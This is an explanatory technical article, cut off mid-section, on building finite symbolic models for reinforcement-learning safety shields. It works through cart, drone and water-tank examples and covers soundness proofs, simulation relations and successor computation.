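# Symbolic World Models for Safety Shields: How Finite Abstractions Are Built, What They Lose and How Their Errors Cause Harm

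## What is a symbolic world model, and how does a shield use it?

A symbolic world model, or finite model, describes an environment with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and explicit rules for which state can follow which. The word "symbolic" distinguishes it from whatever a neural network has encoded in its weights. A program can list all the model's states and trace every consequence of every action.

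A safety shield uses such a finite model to restrict an agent to actions that the model shows to be safe enough. Most of the interest in shields comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A designer can attach a penalty to crashes, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview by several of the technique's developers, points out that even after training there is no guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action. A shield can supply that guarantee, but only relative to its model, so a shield whose model leaves out wind offers no protection against wind.

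### States, actions and cells

A state describes a situation fully enough that knowing more about the past would not help to predict what comes next. The information it must include depends on the system. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is standing still and lethal at high speed. A state that recorded only the car's position would not distinguish the two cases.

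An action is a choice open to the agent. A transition system consists of the states, the actions and, for each state and action, the set of states that can come next. A Markov decision process (MDP) also specifies the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as an MDP. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid, with buildings on some squares and a wind from the southwest. If the drone flies north from square 4A, it arrives at 4B with probability *p* and hits the building at 5B with probability 1 − *p*. Removing the probabilities but keeping the possible outcomes turns the MDP into a transition system in which "north" from 4A can lead to 4B or 5B.

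The drone's grid is already finite, but most physical systems are not, so someone has to reduce them to a finite model. For example, a cart on a straight track 4 m long has infinitely many concrete states (full situations of the real system), because its position can be any real number between 0 and 4. The cart has two actions. "Stay" leaves it where it is, and "go" moves it 0.6 m forward and then stops it. Because the cart is always at rest between actions, the state doesn't need to include speed. The final metre of the track is unsafe.

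We can get a finite model by dividing the track into four 1 m cells, numbered 0 to 3. A cell is a region of the continuous space that the model treats as a single abstract state. The abstraction map is the function that assigns each concrete state its abstract state. Here it rounds the position down, so a cart at 2.3 m is in cell 2.

| Cell | Positions | "stay" leads to | "go" can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
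| 0 | 0 to 1 m | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 m | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 m | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 (unsafe) | 3 to 4 m | 3 | 3 (end of the track) |

"Go" has two possible outcomes in the first three cells because the cell number does not give the cart's exact position. A cart in the first 40 cm of cell *k* is still in cell *k* after moving 0.6 m, while a cart further along crosses into cell *k* + 1. The real cart's motion is deterministic, so the uncertainty in the table comes entirely from the rounding.

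An abstraction can also discard whole features. In the drone example, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the location of the delivery target, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The agent still needs the target's location to make the delivery, but the shield's model can omit it and so be much smaller than the one the agent would need to plan the whole task.

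### From model checking to shields

Searching a finite model for violations is much older than its use on learning agents. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, as a way to specify what programs should do. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed model checking in the early 1980s. A model checker takes a finite model of a design and a formula, and searches for a run of the model that violates the formula. Because the model is finite, the checker can do this by exploring a graph of the model's states. This graph can become too large to search, because each component added to the design multiplies the number of states.

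*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way around this for hardware. When a design is too big to verify, or its supplier will not hand over the source code, the design is left unverified and a small component is attached to correct its output. The paper's example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may take in pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and it may be impossible to prove anything about it. But only a few rules are critical: the lights must never be green for both roads, they must be red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not switch from one road to the other without an interval of red for both.

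Bloem and colleagues required the shield to satisfy correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the controller and shield together obey the rules, whatever the controller does. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could trivially satisfy the rules by keeping every light red.

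The traffic-light shield needs no model of the world because its rules concern things it can set directly. If it outputs red, the light is red. A shield for a physical agent does need a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields to learning agents, gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. To enforce "never go over the edge", a shield has to slow the car long before anything abnormal happens. It therefore has to plan ahead, which requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. The model can be coarse, with finitely many states even where the real environment has infinitely many, provided that it covers everything the real environment might do. In the version presented at the AAAI conference in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the method's main downside, but argue that it is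 unavoidable when the permissible actions depend on the state of the environment.

### From a formula to a game

Shields mostly enforce safety specifications, which are requirements whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. An example is "the cart never enters cell 3", which is violated as soon as the cart enters that cell. "The cart eventually reaches cell 2" is not a safety specification, because the cart might still get there after any number of steps. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that violates the safety specification no matter how the run continues. For the specification about cell 3, the cell sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 is a bad prefix.

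The restriction makes checking computationally easier. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) explain in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* that checkers for general temporal properties have to look for bad cycles, which are loops that a run could repeat forever. For safety properties, Kupferman and Vardi could search for bad prefixes instead, which needs only a simple sweep forwards or backwards through the states.

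The check starts by turning the formula into an automaton. In linear temporal logic, the cart's specification is G ¬unsafe, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The matching safety automaton reads the run one step at a time and has two states, "fine" and "error". It moves permanently to "error" when it reads cell 3, so it recognises exactly the bad prefixes.

This automaton is barely needed, because the cell number alone shows whether the rule has been broken. Suppose the cart's motor overheats if the cart goes twice in a row. The extra rule is G(go → X ¬go), where X means "at the next step". The cell number is no longer enough, because whether a cart in cell 1 may go also depends on whether it went at the previous step. The automaton therefore needs separate states for "rested" and "just moved", plus the error state.

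The product construction then combines the automaton with the finite model by pairing their states. With both rules in force, the product has six pairs besides the error state, since each of cells 0, 1 and 2 is paired with "rested" or "just moved". From (1, rested), "go" can lead to (1, just moved) or (2, just moved). From (1, just moved), "go" leads to the error state. The product's states now hold the memory that the formula requires, so the shield only has to enforce a rule about which states to avoid. Cano and colleagues use the same construction for limits on acceleration and jerk. A limit on acceleration concerns three consecutive positions, so no single position can violate it, but a state that stores recent positions can.

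Alshiekh and colleagues' finite model is an automaton with an error state, which it enters if the environment does something the model rules out. In the combined game, any state where the model has failed in this way counts as a win for the agent. They call these "paradise states". Without this rule, the shield would have to guard against any behavior at all from the environment, and in most situations no action would qualify as safe. The guarantee therefore holds only as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows.

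The last step treats the product as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and then the environment picks any next state that the model lists for that action. The agent wins if the play never reaches an error state. Ordinary model checking assumes that the system's behaviour is fixed, but a learning agent's behaviour keeps changing. The game is therefore used to find the states from which the agent *can* stay safe, whatever the environment does.

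The opponent's move represents a gust of wind in the drone example and the cart's exact position within its cell in the cart example, so the environment need not be hostile. The worst-case treatment ignores how likely each outcome is. Where safety cannot be guaranteed, a shield can instead tolerate a small probability of harm.

### The safe set and the most permissive strategy

Write F for the set of cells that the specification allows, which for the cart with its single original rule is {0, 1, 2}. Write Post(c, a) for the set of cells to which action *a* can lead from cell *c*. In this notation, the safe set that Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute is the largest set S for which

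S = F ∩ { c : some action a has Post(c, a) ⊆ S }.

A cell is safe if the specification allows it and the agent has at least one action there whose possible outcomes are all safe cells. This definition is circular because S appears on both sides, so S has to be defined as the largest solution. For the cart, every subset of {0, 1, 2} solves the equation, including the empty set, and a shield built on the empty set would permit no actions.

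A simple procedure finds the largest solution. It starts with all of F and repeatedly removes every cell in which no action is certain to keep the system within the current set, until a round removes nothing. It must stop because there are finitely many cells and removed cells never return.

For the cart, the first round starts from {0, 1, 2}. In each of these cells, "stay" leads back to the same cell, so no cell is removed and S = {0, 1, 2} after one round.

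A small change to the cart example shows why the procedure needs repetition. Suppose the track slopes from the 2 m mark onwards, so that even a cart that "stays" in cell 2 may slide into cell 3. Both actions in cell 2 can then end in the unsafe cell, so the first round removes cell 2. The second round starts from {0, 1}. In cell 1, "go" might reach the removed cell 2, but "stay" is still safe, so the procedure keeps cell 1 and ends with S = {0, 1}. Könighofer and colleagues call a state like cell 2 dangerous, because it is not itself unsafe but the environment can force the system from there into an unsafe state. They compute the dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones, which gives the same answer in time proportional to the size of the graph. In the drone example, this method first marks the squares from which the wind can force a crash in one step, then those where it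 takes two steps, then three.

Once the safe set is known, the shield follows directly:

ν(c) = { a : Post(c, a) ⊆ S }.

This function ν, the most permissive strategy, assigns to each cell all the actions certain to lead back into the safe set. For the original cart on its level track, ν is as follows.

| Cell | Permitted actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay, go | "go" leads to 0 or 1, both safe |
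| 1 | stay, go | "go" leads to 1 or 2, both safe |
| 2 | stay | "go" could lead to 3 |
| 3 | none | the run has already failed |

The agent can take the permitted actions in any order, for as long as it likes, because each one leads to a cell with at least one permitted action. This keeps the agent safe whether or not it is competent. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states as a formal proposition that every outcome of any strategy is safe once the shield has removed the other actions. A shield could not permit more on the same model and still guarantee safety because, as Cano and colleagues note, the most permissive strategy disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

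Cell 3 is a stuck state, one in which the shield permits no action. A cart that starts in the safe set and behaves as the model describes never reaches it. A real cart might if the model is wrong, so designers give the shield a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues mention a fixed emergency action such as braking or landing. Tempestpy, a software library that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, falls back on the least risky actions available.

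A shield is sound if, under stated assumptions, every action it permits meets the specification in the real system. It is conservative if it also blocks actions that are in fact safe. The cart's shield is both. With the action "go", a cart starting at 2.3 m stops at 2.9 m, still on the safe part of the track, while one starting at 2.5 m ends at 3.1 m, in the forbidden stretch. The finite model has a single entry for the two starting positions, so the shield has to block "go" in both.

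### Why a shield forbids what only might fail

In the cart example, the blocked action would cause harm from more than half the positions in cell 2. The water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues illustrates the same point in a case where harm may be quite improbable. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Consumers draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to protect the valve. The agent's task is to save energy on heating, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

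Because of the three-second rule, the agent cannot immediately undo a change to the valve. Suppose the tank holds 3.5 litres and the agent wants to close the valve. If nobody draws water in the next three seconds, closing is harmless. If consumers draw the full litre per second, the tank will hold only half a litre by the time the valve can open again, and the specification automaton counts any level below 1 litre as a failure. The finite model allows both outcomes and contains no information about which is more likely. The shield therefore blocks "close" and keeps the valve open until the tank reaches 4 litres.

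A similar limit applies at the top. Three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate add 6 litres, and the automaton treats any level above 99 litres as a failure, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. These figures come from solving the game and do not appear in the specification. The computer solved the game, which has 602 states, in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For any action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with both the finite model and everything observed so far, in which that action carries a nonzero probability of a later violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment the model covers must therefore block the action, even if, as seems likely, consumers rarely draw water at full rate for three seconds in a row.

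The argument is correct, but "minimal" here means minimal given the model. The actual tank may behave much less badly than the worst environment the model allows, in which case the shield loses some performance without improving safety. A tighter model can reduce this loss. For example, if measurements established that consumers never draw more than half a litre per second, the same computation would permit closing the valve at a lower level.

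### Shielding during training and after it

All of this computation takes place before the agent acts, so the shield has little to do at run time. If a sensor measures the cart's position as 2.3 m, the abstraction map converts this to cell 2, and the shield looks up the actions permitted there. In Tempestpy, the user has to write the abstraction map as a short function, which Pranger and Könighofer call the translation function. The lookup works only if the sensor reading is enough to identify the abstract state, so shields for partly hidden states need more than this lookup.

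A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In the first arrangement, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which in cell 2 contains only "stay". In the second, it replaces a bad choice, so if the agent outputs "go" in cell 2, the cart stays anyway. The first arrangement needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while the second works with any agent, including one that has finished training. Könighofer and colleagues call these arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding. Brorholt and colleagues use the same terms for a difference in timing. Their pre-shield is active while the agent learns, and their post-shield is added only afterwards.

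When a shield overwrites an action during training, the learning algorithm needs a rule for assigning the reward. Suppose the agent chose "go" and the shield replaced it with "stay". Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first is to record a penalty for "go", so that the agent learns to avoid it without the cart ever having entered cell 3, but nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of such choices. The second is to assign "go" the reward that "stay" earned, which gives the agent no reason to stop choosing "go". With either option, the shield has to remain in place after training, because an agent that behaved perfectly with a shield may not be safe without one.

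In their experiments, a simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training when it had no shield, and never crashed with one. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. The absence of crashes is limited evidence that shields work. In the grid-world experiments, for instance, the shield came from an exact model of the grid, so a theorem already ruled out violations. The experiments do provide evidence about learning speed, which the theorem did not settle. The shielded agents mostly learned faster, presumably because they lost no time to failures.

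In a larger grid with a moving opponent, however, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions, the shield chose the first safe one, and the agent was not penalized for being corrected. Otherwise, it settled for a worse route. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a restrictive shield can hinder learning, since an agent may need to explore unsafe states to understand its task.

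Brorholt and colleagues compared training an agent under a shield with adding the shield only after training. In their cruise control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent trained under the shield reached an average cost of 6,912, where lower is better, while the agent that got the shield afterwards averaged 11,371. Choosing the replacement actions more cleverly lowered the second figure to 10,768 at best. Their explanation is that an agent trained without a shield may settle on a strategy that depends on unsafe moves. When the shield later blocks those moves, the strategy is left incomplete, whereas an agent trained under the shield has learned to do well with the actions that remain. Penalties alone were not enough in any of their tasks, since heavier ones reduced the number of violations without ensuring that there were none.

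## When does a safety proof on the finite model hold for the real system?

The calculation behind the cart's shield used only cell numbers, but the safety requirement applies to the cart's exact position, which must stay outside the last metre of track. The result about cells carries over to the real cart only if the finite model contains every transition that the real system can make. Transitions that exist only in the model don't invalidate the proof, but they can make the shield more conservative.

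### The soundness theorem

Let Next(x, a) be the set of concrete states that the real system can reach in one step from the concrete state x under action a, and let H be the abstraction map. For the cart, Next(2.5 m, go) contains only the position 3.1 m, and H(3.1 m) is cell 3. The finite model is an over-approximation if, for every x and every action a that it offers in H(x), the real system can also take a in x, and

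H(x′) ∈ Post(H(x), a) for every x′ in Next(x, a).

In other words, whatever the real system does next, the model lists the cell in which it ends up.

If the model meets this condition, the real system starts in a cell of the safe set S, and the agent takes only actions that the most permissive strategy ν allows in the current cell, then the real system never leaves the cells of S. Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017) state this theorem in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* for any "safety controller", meaning ν or any stricter rule that never leads to a stuck state.

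The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. The initial state's cell is in S by assumption. Suppose the system later reaches a state x with H(x) in S. Every cell in S has at least one permitted action, so the agent can choose one, say a. Post(H(x), a) ⊆ S by the definition of ν. The real system moves to some x′ in Next(x, a), and because the model is an over-approximation, H(x′) is in Post(H(x), a). Therefore H(x′) is also in S, and the same argument applies from x′. Since S contains only cells that the specification allows, the run never becomes unsafe.

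Every violation of a safety specification occurs after finitely many steps, so a proof for runs of every finite length also covers infinite runs. The proof also reduces infinitely many positions to a short list of checks. The cart has three safe cells and two actions, so six entries must be correct.

### What one missing transition does

Removing the transition from cell 2 to cell 3 under "go" from the cart's table gives a reduced model in which Post(2, go) is {2}. This set lies inside S, so the shield permits "go" in cell 2. A designer could miss the transition by testing "go" only from positions near the start of cell 2, since a cart that starts at 2.1 m stops at 2.7 m, still in cell 2.

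Only one step of the induction fails, the step from "the real system moves to x′" to "H(x′) is in Post(H(x), a)". A cart at 2.5 m is in a cell of S and takes the permitted action go. But it stops at 3.1 m, in cell 3, which Post(2, go) no longer contains.

Some omissions are harmless. On the level track, deleting the transition from cell 1 to cell 2 under "go" does not change which actions the shield permits, because cell 2 is safe. On the sloping track, where a cart in cell 2 may slide forward whatever it does, the same deletion makes the shield permit "go" in cell 1. A cart at 1.5 m then drives to 2.1 m and may slide from there into the forbidden stretch. The error is in the entry for cell 1, two cells away from where the harm occurs.

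### Over-approximation and under-approximation

The practice of proving properties on models with too many transitions comes from the verification of programs and circuits. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) requires an abstract model to include a transition between two abstract states whenever the program can move between any two concrete states they represent. The smallest such model, like the cart's table, contains only the transitions this rule requires, but a model with additional transitions is also valid. The smallest model often takes too much computation to build, so Clarke and colleagues derived a slightly larger one directly from the program's text. They used this method to verify a processor's arithmetic unit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

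They proved that if a property of all runs holds on the abstract model, it also holds for the program. If the property fails on the model, it may still hold for the program, because the run that violates it may be spurious, meaning that only the model can produce it.

An under-approximation can help find faults, but it cannot justify a shield. It omits some of what the real system can do, so finding no violation in it does not prove the real system safe. A violation found in it can be conclusive, but only if every concrete state in a cell can make each transition the model gives that cell. For the cart, such a model would keep "stay" and lose "go" in all three safe cells, because no single outcome of "go" is available from every position in the cell.

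### Simulation, bisimulation and alternating simulation

The condition in the soundness theorem belongs to a family of relations between transition systems, the oldest of which is simulation. A finite model simulates a real system if their states can be related so that, whenever a real state x is related to a model state c and the real system can move from x to x′, the model can move from c to some c′ related to x′. *Alternating Refinement Relations*, by Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, describes simulation as a game in which an antagonist moves the first system and a protagonist has to match each move in the second. The second system simulates the first if the protagonist can keep matching forever. Simulation lets us carry safety proofs about all runs of the model over to the real system, because if no run of the model does something bad, no run of the real system does either.

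Bisimulation requires a single relation under which each system can match every move of the other. Clarke and colleagues consider abstractions that are exact in this sense. For these, a formula of the temporal logic CTL*, which has operators for both "on every run" and "on some run", is true of the model exactly when it is true of the program. If the cart's "go" covered exactly 1 m, the four-cell model would be bisimilar to the cart, because "go" would move it from any position in cell *k* to cell *k* + 1 (or to the end of the track). With a step of 0.6 m, the two are not bisimilar, because the model can go from cell 2 to cell 3, but a cart at 2.3 m only reaches 2.9 m, which is still in cell 2.

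Neither relation is quite right for control. Ordinary simulation treats all transitions alike, whether the agent or the environment chooses between them. For example, suppose a model of a car has the actions "brake" and "coast", but the real car's brakes have failed. The model still simulates the real car, because it includes everything the real car can do. But a strategy that relies on "brake" won't work in the real car.

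Alur and colleagues introduced alternating simulation to separate the two kinds of choice. For a controller, the definition reads as follows. For every related pair (x, c) and every action b that the model offers in c, there is an action a available in x such that, for every x′ in Next(x, a), there is some c′ in Post(c, b) related to x′. As a game, each round has four moves:

1. The antagonist picks an action in the model.
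2. The protagonist picks an action in the real system to match it.
3. The antagonist picks the outcome in the real system.
4. The protagonist picks a matching outcome in the model.

The car without brakes fails at the second move. Alur and colleagues proved that when alternating simulation holds between two systems, if a component such as a controller can force some result in the first system however its environment behaves, it can force the same result in the second. They also showed that a computer can check the relation in polynomial time for finite systems. A physical system usually has infinitely many states, so designers build the model to satisfy the relation rather than checking it afterwards.

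### Why alternating simulation can be too weak

Alternating simulation guarantees that a suitable controller for the real system exists, but that controller may be impractical. The definition twice requires only that a suitable choice exist, and some component has to make each choice while the system is running.

The action a may depend on the exact state x. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives a small example in which two real states share one abstract state. In one, input 1 produces the move the model contains, and input 0 leaves the system where it is. In the other, the inputs are swapped. The alternating simulation exists, but a controller that knows only the abstract state cannot tell which input to send.

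The matching outcome c′ can also cause problems when cells overlap. *Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a real state lies in two cells, *b* and *c*. The strategy found on the model passes through *b*, where its action translates into an input that leads to the goal. In *c*, the same action translates into a different input, which leads to an obstacle. A controller that uses only the current real state cannot determine which of the two cells the plan has reached, and one of its possible runs hits the obstacle. The general remedy is for the controller to store the previous abstract state and action and use the model to find which cells can follow. The controller then in effect contains the finite model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions, as Reissig and colleagues point out.

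Calbert and colleagues prove that this second problem disappears if every concrete state belongs to exactly one cell. But an imprecise sensor has the same effect as overlapping cells. If the cart's sensor is accurate to 10 cm and reads 2.0 m, the cart could be in cell 1 or cell 2.

### Feedback refinement relations

Reissig and colleagues solved both problems by strengthening the definition. Let Q(x) be the set of abstract states that may stand for the concrete state x. Q is a feedback refinement relation if the following holds for every x, every c in Q(x) and every action a that the model offers in c:

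- The real system can take the same action a in x.
- For every x′ in Next(x, a), all of Q(x′) lies in Post(c, a).

The first condition removes the need to translate actions, so the controller no longer needs to know the exact state. The second replaces "some matching outcome" with "every matching outcome", so the controller may pick any abstract state consistent with the current reading, without remembering the previous abstract state. At run time, the controller consists of the strategy computed on the model and a quantizer, which turns each measurement into an abstract state.

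When each concrete state has a single abstract state, Q is the abstraction map H, and the definition becomes the over-approximation condition from the soundness theorem. The cart's shield therefore already relies on a feedback refinement relation. These relations suit shields in general, because a shield usually passes the agent's action to the machine and cannot replace it with an equivalent one.

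Reissig and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that every controller that can run on the model, when connected to the real system through the quantizer, produces only behaviour the model contains. Then Q must be a feedback refinement relation. A missing transition may be harmless under one fixed specification, as on the level track, but a designer who wants to reuse the model cannot assume it will be harmless under specifications not yet written.

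The simpler controller can't solve some tasks that a controller with access to the exact state can. Calbert and colleagues give the example of a point on a line that has to reach 0. The model has three cells: the negative numbers, 0 and the positive numbers. Under a feedback refinement relation, the controller must apply the same displacement everywhere in a cell, and no single displacement takes every negative number to 0. The task therefore has no solution on the model, although a controller that reads the position x can easily solve the real task by moving by −x. Calbert and colleagues propose an intermediate relation that keeps the "every matching outcome" condition but lets the input vary within a cell.

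Listing every matching outcome also enlarges the model when cells overlap. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which a single action needs 4 successor cells under alternating simulation, but 15 if the model must include every cell the system might enter. More successors give the environment more options in the game, so the shield is likely to block more actions. This is usually a good trade for a safety shield, because otherwise the shield, which is supposed to be simple and trustworthy, would have to run a large model.

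### What the guarantee assumes

Each step of the induction depends on a fact about the real system that the mathematics cannot supply.

Next must describe the dynamics of the machine that is actually running, but it doesn't have to be precise. The cart's table remains valid for any cart whose "go" covers between 0 and 1 m, because such a cart always ends up in its own cell or the next one. If "go" can cover 1.2 m, a cart at 1.9 m can jump from cell 1 to cell 3, and the shield permits the move.

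Disturbances must have a known bound. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (Meyer and Dimarogonas, 2017) describes the system by ẋ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance confined to a bounded set. A cell's successors then include every cell the system could reach under any disturbance in that set. Without a bound, the model would have to allow for a gust carrying a drone from any cell to any other. Reissig and colleagues treat imperfect motors similarly, by adding to Next the results of anything the motor might do instead of following the command.

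The shield must read the abstract state correctly. If a sensor can be wrong by half a metre, it may report a cart at 2.45 m as being at 1.95 m, and the shield then permits a "go" that ends at 3.05 m. The remedy is to permit an action only if it is allowed in every cell consistent with the reading. Keeping the exact quantizer and adding the sensor's error to the model's transitions is not equivalent, as a counterexample from Reissig and colleagues shows. Their sensor can confuse states *b* and *c*, which need different inputs to reach the goal. The proof succeeds on the model with extra transitions because the system there is in *b* whenever the sensor reports *b*. But the real system can stay in *c* forever while the sensor keeps reporting *b* and the controller keeps sending the wrong input.

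The labels on unsafe states must also be correct. Calbert and colleagues require every cell that touches an obstacle to count as an obstacle. Suppose the forbidden stretch of track began at 2.8 m instead of 3 m. All of cell 2 would then have to count as unsafe, so the safe set would shrink to cells 0 and 1 and the cart would lose 80 cm of permitted track. Labelling cell 2 by its midpoint would keep that track, but the proof would no longer hold because part of a cell labelled safe would be forbidden.

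Finally, the shield's decisions have to arrive on time. Meyer and Dimarogonas compute transitions for a fixed sampling period during which the control input stays constant. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s and its shield responds 50 ms late, the car moves another 1.5 m under the old command, and the model contains no transition for that. A shield that responds on time still checks the state only at the sampling instants. If a cart overshoots to 3.1 m and rolls back to 2.9 m before the next reading, it has broken the rule, but the model doesn't record it. Reissig and colleagues allow for this by tightening the specification so that if the samples are safe, the motion between them is too. For the cart, this could mean starting the forbidden stretch earlier by the largest possible overshoot.

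A proof on the model cannot show whether these assumptions are true, and if any of them is false, the shield can permit harmful actions.

### Why reaching a goal is harder to prove

"The cart eventually reaches cell 2" is also a claim about every run, so a proof of it on an over-approximation would be as valid as a proof of safety. However, the over-approximation may not allow a proof of this claim.

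Suppose the cart starts in cell 0 and always chooses "go". Even from the beginning of the track, it stops at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.4 m, so it reaches cell 2 in at most four moves. In the finite model, however, "go" from cell 0 can lead back to cell 0. The table allows this every time, so the model contains a run that stays in cell 0 forever, and no strategy on the model can guarantee that the cart reaches cell 2.

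The same loop is harmless for the rule "never enter cell 3", because a cart that stays in cell 0 forever is safe. Extra transitions can also block a safety proof if they leave no cell with a safe action, but the agent often still has a cautious option, such as staying put. A proof that the agent makes progress towards a goal is easier to block, since a single spurious loop that the agent can't avoid is enough.

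When a specification holds for the real system but fails on the model, Meyer and Dimarogonas split the cells responsible and try again. Half-metre cells are enough for the cart. A 0.6 m step always takes the cart out of its current cell, so "go" can no longer lead back to the same cell. On this model, the cart provably reaches the 2 m mark within four moves.

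## How is the finite model built when the dynamics are known?

A designer can fill in the cart's eight-entry table with mental arithmetic. Models of realistic systems often have millions of cells, so a program usually has to fill in the table from equations of motion or a simulator. The soundness theorem applies only if each entry lists every cell the real system could enter.

### Choosing the variables

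The designer first decides which variables the finite model will track. Each extra variable multiplies the number of cells, so leaving out every variable that does not affect safety keeps the model smaller.

A standard test case is a bouncing ball, which Brorholt and colleagues used in 2023. A player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball, and fails if it comes to rest. A hit drives the ball downwards, but works only if the ball is at least 4 m above the ground. The ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce, so it eventually comes to rest if nobody hits it.

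A simulation of this game tracks the ball's height and velocity, a timer for the player's decisions, and the number of hits so far, which the player tries to keep low. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) describes a tool that builds shields from such simulations. Its rule of thumb is to omit any variable that has the same value whenever the agent acts, or that only records performance. The timer is always 0 when the player decides, and the hit count only records performance, so the remaining variables are height and velocity.

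Omitting the wrong variable can make the shield unsound. A simulation requires a value for every variable, so Coshy fixes each omitted one at its initial value. Suppose a loaded cart rolls further than an empty one. If the designer omits the load and the simulation starts with an empty cart, the table will lack the transitions that only a loaded cart can make.

The specification can also add variables to the model. For example, limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) force the model to store recent positions. Cano and colleagues proved that a shield for a limit on the *k*-th derivative of position never needs to remember more than the last *k* positions, and that when *k* is 2 or more, some cases require all *k*. Jerk is the third derivative of position, so a jerk limit can mean that each state must store three positions instead of one.

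### Bounding the space and cutting it into cells

A finite number of equal-sized cells can cover only a bounded region. The ends of the track limit the cart's position, but the ball has no obvious maximum height or speed. A grid might cover heights up to 11 m and speeds up to 13 m/s in either direction, but the ball can still leave that range.

Coshy sends every such exit to one extra cell that leads only back to itself. By default it reports an error when an exit occurs, but the user can instead declare the extra cell safe or unsafe, or have the tool classify it by testing some states outside the grid. If the cell counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive, but the model no longer tracks the ball after an exit, so the shield is sound only if no failure can follow. Reissig and colleagues take the cautious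 option and give the cells outside their grid no available actions, so a controller has to avoid them.

Some unbounded variables need no limit because they repeat. A vehicle can keep turning left forever, but it faces the same way after each full turn. Reissig and colleagues prove that cells can wrap around in such cases without invalidating the model.

The simplest approach is to divide the space within the bounds into a regular grid of boxes, using a width the user picks for each variable. With widths of 0.01 m and 0.01 m/s, one of the ball's cells contains every state with a height from 5.00 to 5.01 m and a velocity from 2.00 to 2.01 m/s. Cells of unequal size can work better, but the methods for finding a cell's successors are much the same.

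### Writing the transitions by hand

The most direct way to fill in the table is to write out the environment's rules. In the Tempestpy workflow, the user does this in PRISM, a modelling language whose programs consist of variables with finite ranges and commands that change them. Each command has a condition and a list of possible results. For the cart, the condition could be that the cell number is below 3 and the agent chooses "go", and the possible results could be that the cell number stays the same or rises by one. The software expands the commands into a full list of states and computes the shield from it.

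Pranger and Könighofer regard writing this model as the main remaining obstacle for users, because it takes skill in the modelling language and judgement about which details to drop. Users can also make mistakes. If a user forgets that the cell number can rise by one, the software will compute a shield for a cart that never moves, because it has no other description of the cart to check the model against.

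To avoid this, Pranger and Könighofer built MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with features such as slippery tiles and patrolling opponents. It generates the PRISM model from the same definition that runs the environment, so the model matches the environment by construction. This works because the grid worlds are already finite and their rules are written in code. For a continuous system, someone first has to work out which cells can follow which, and with more than a few dozen cells, this has to be done by computer.

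### Computing successors with a guarantee

Reissig and colleagues compute successors with a growth bound. For a cell with centre *c* that extends a distance *r* to each side, and an action that lasts for a time τ, the program first solves the equations of motion starting at *c* to find where the system ends up after τ. It then calculates a distance *r*′ such that no system starting elsewhere in the cell can end up further than *r*′ from that end point. It draws a box that extends *r*′ to each side of the end point and lists every cell that the box touches.

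With a single variable, their formula for this distance becomes

r′ = e^(Lτ) · r + w · (e^(Lτ) − 1) / L.

Here *w* is the largest disturbance, and *L* is an upper limit on how much the system's rate of change increases per unit increase in its state. The first term describes how systems that start close together move apart, and the second describes how the effect of the disturbance builds up. If *L* is 0, the formula reduces to *r* + *w*τ. With several variables, *L* becomes a matrix of limits on partial derivatives, and each variable has its own distance.

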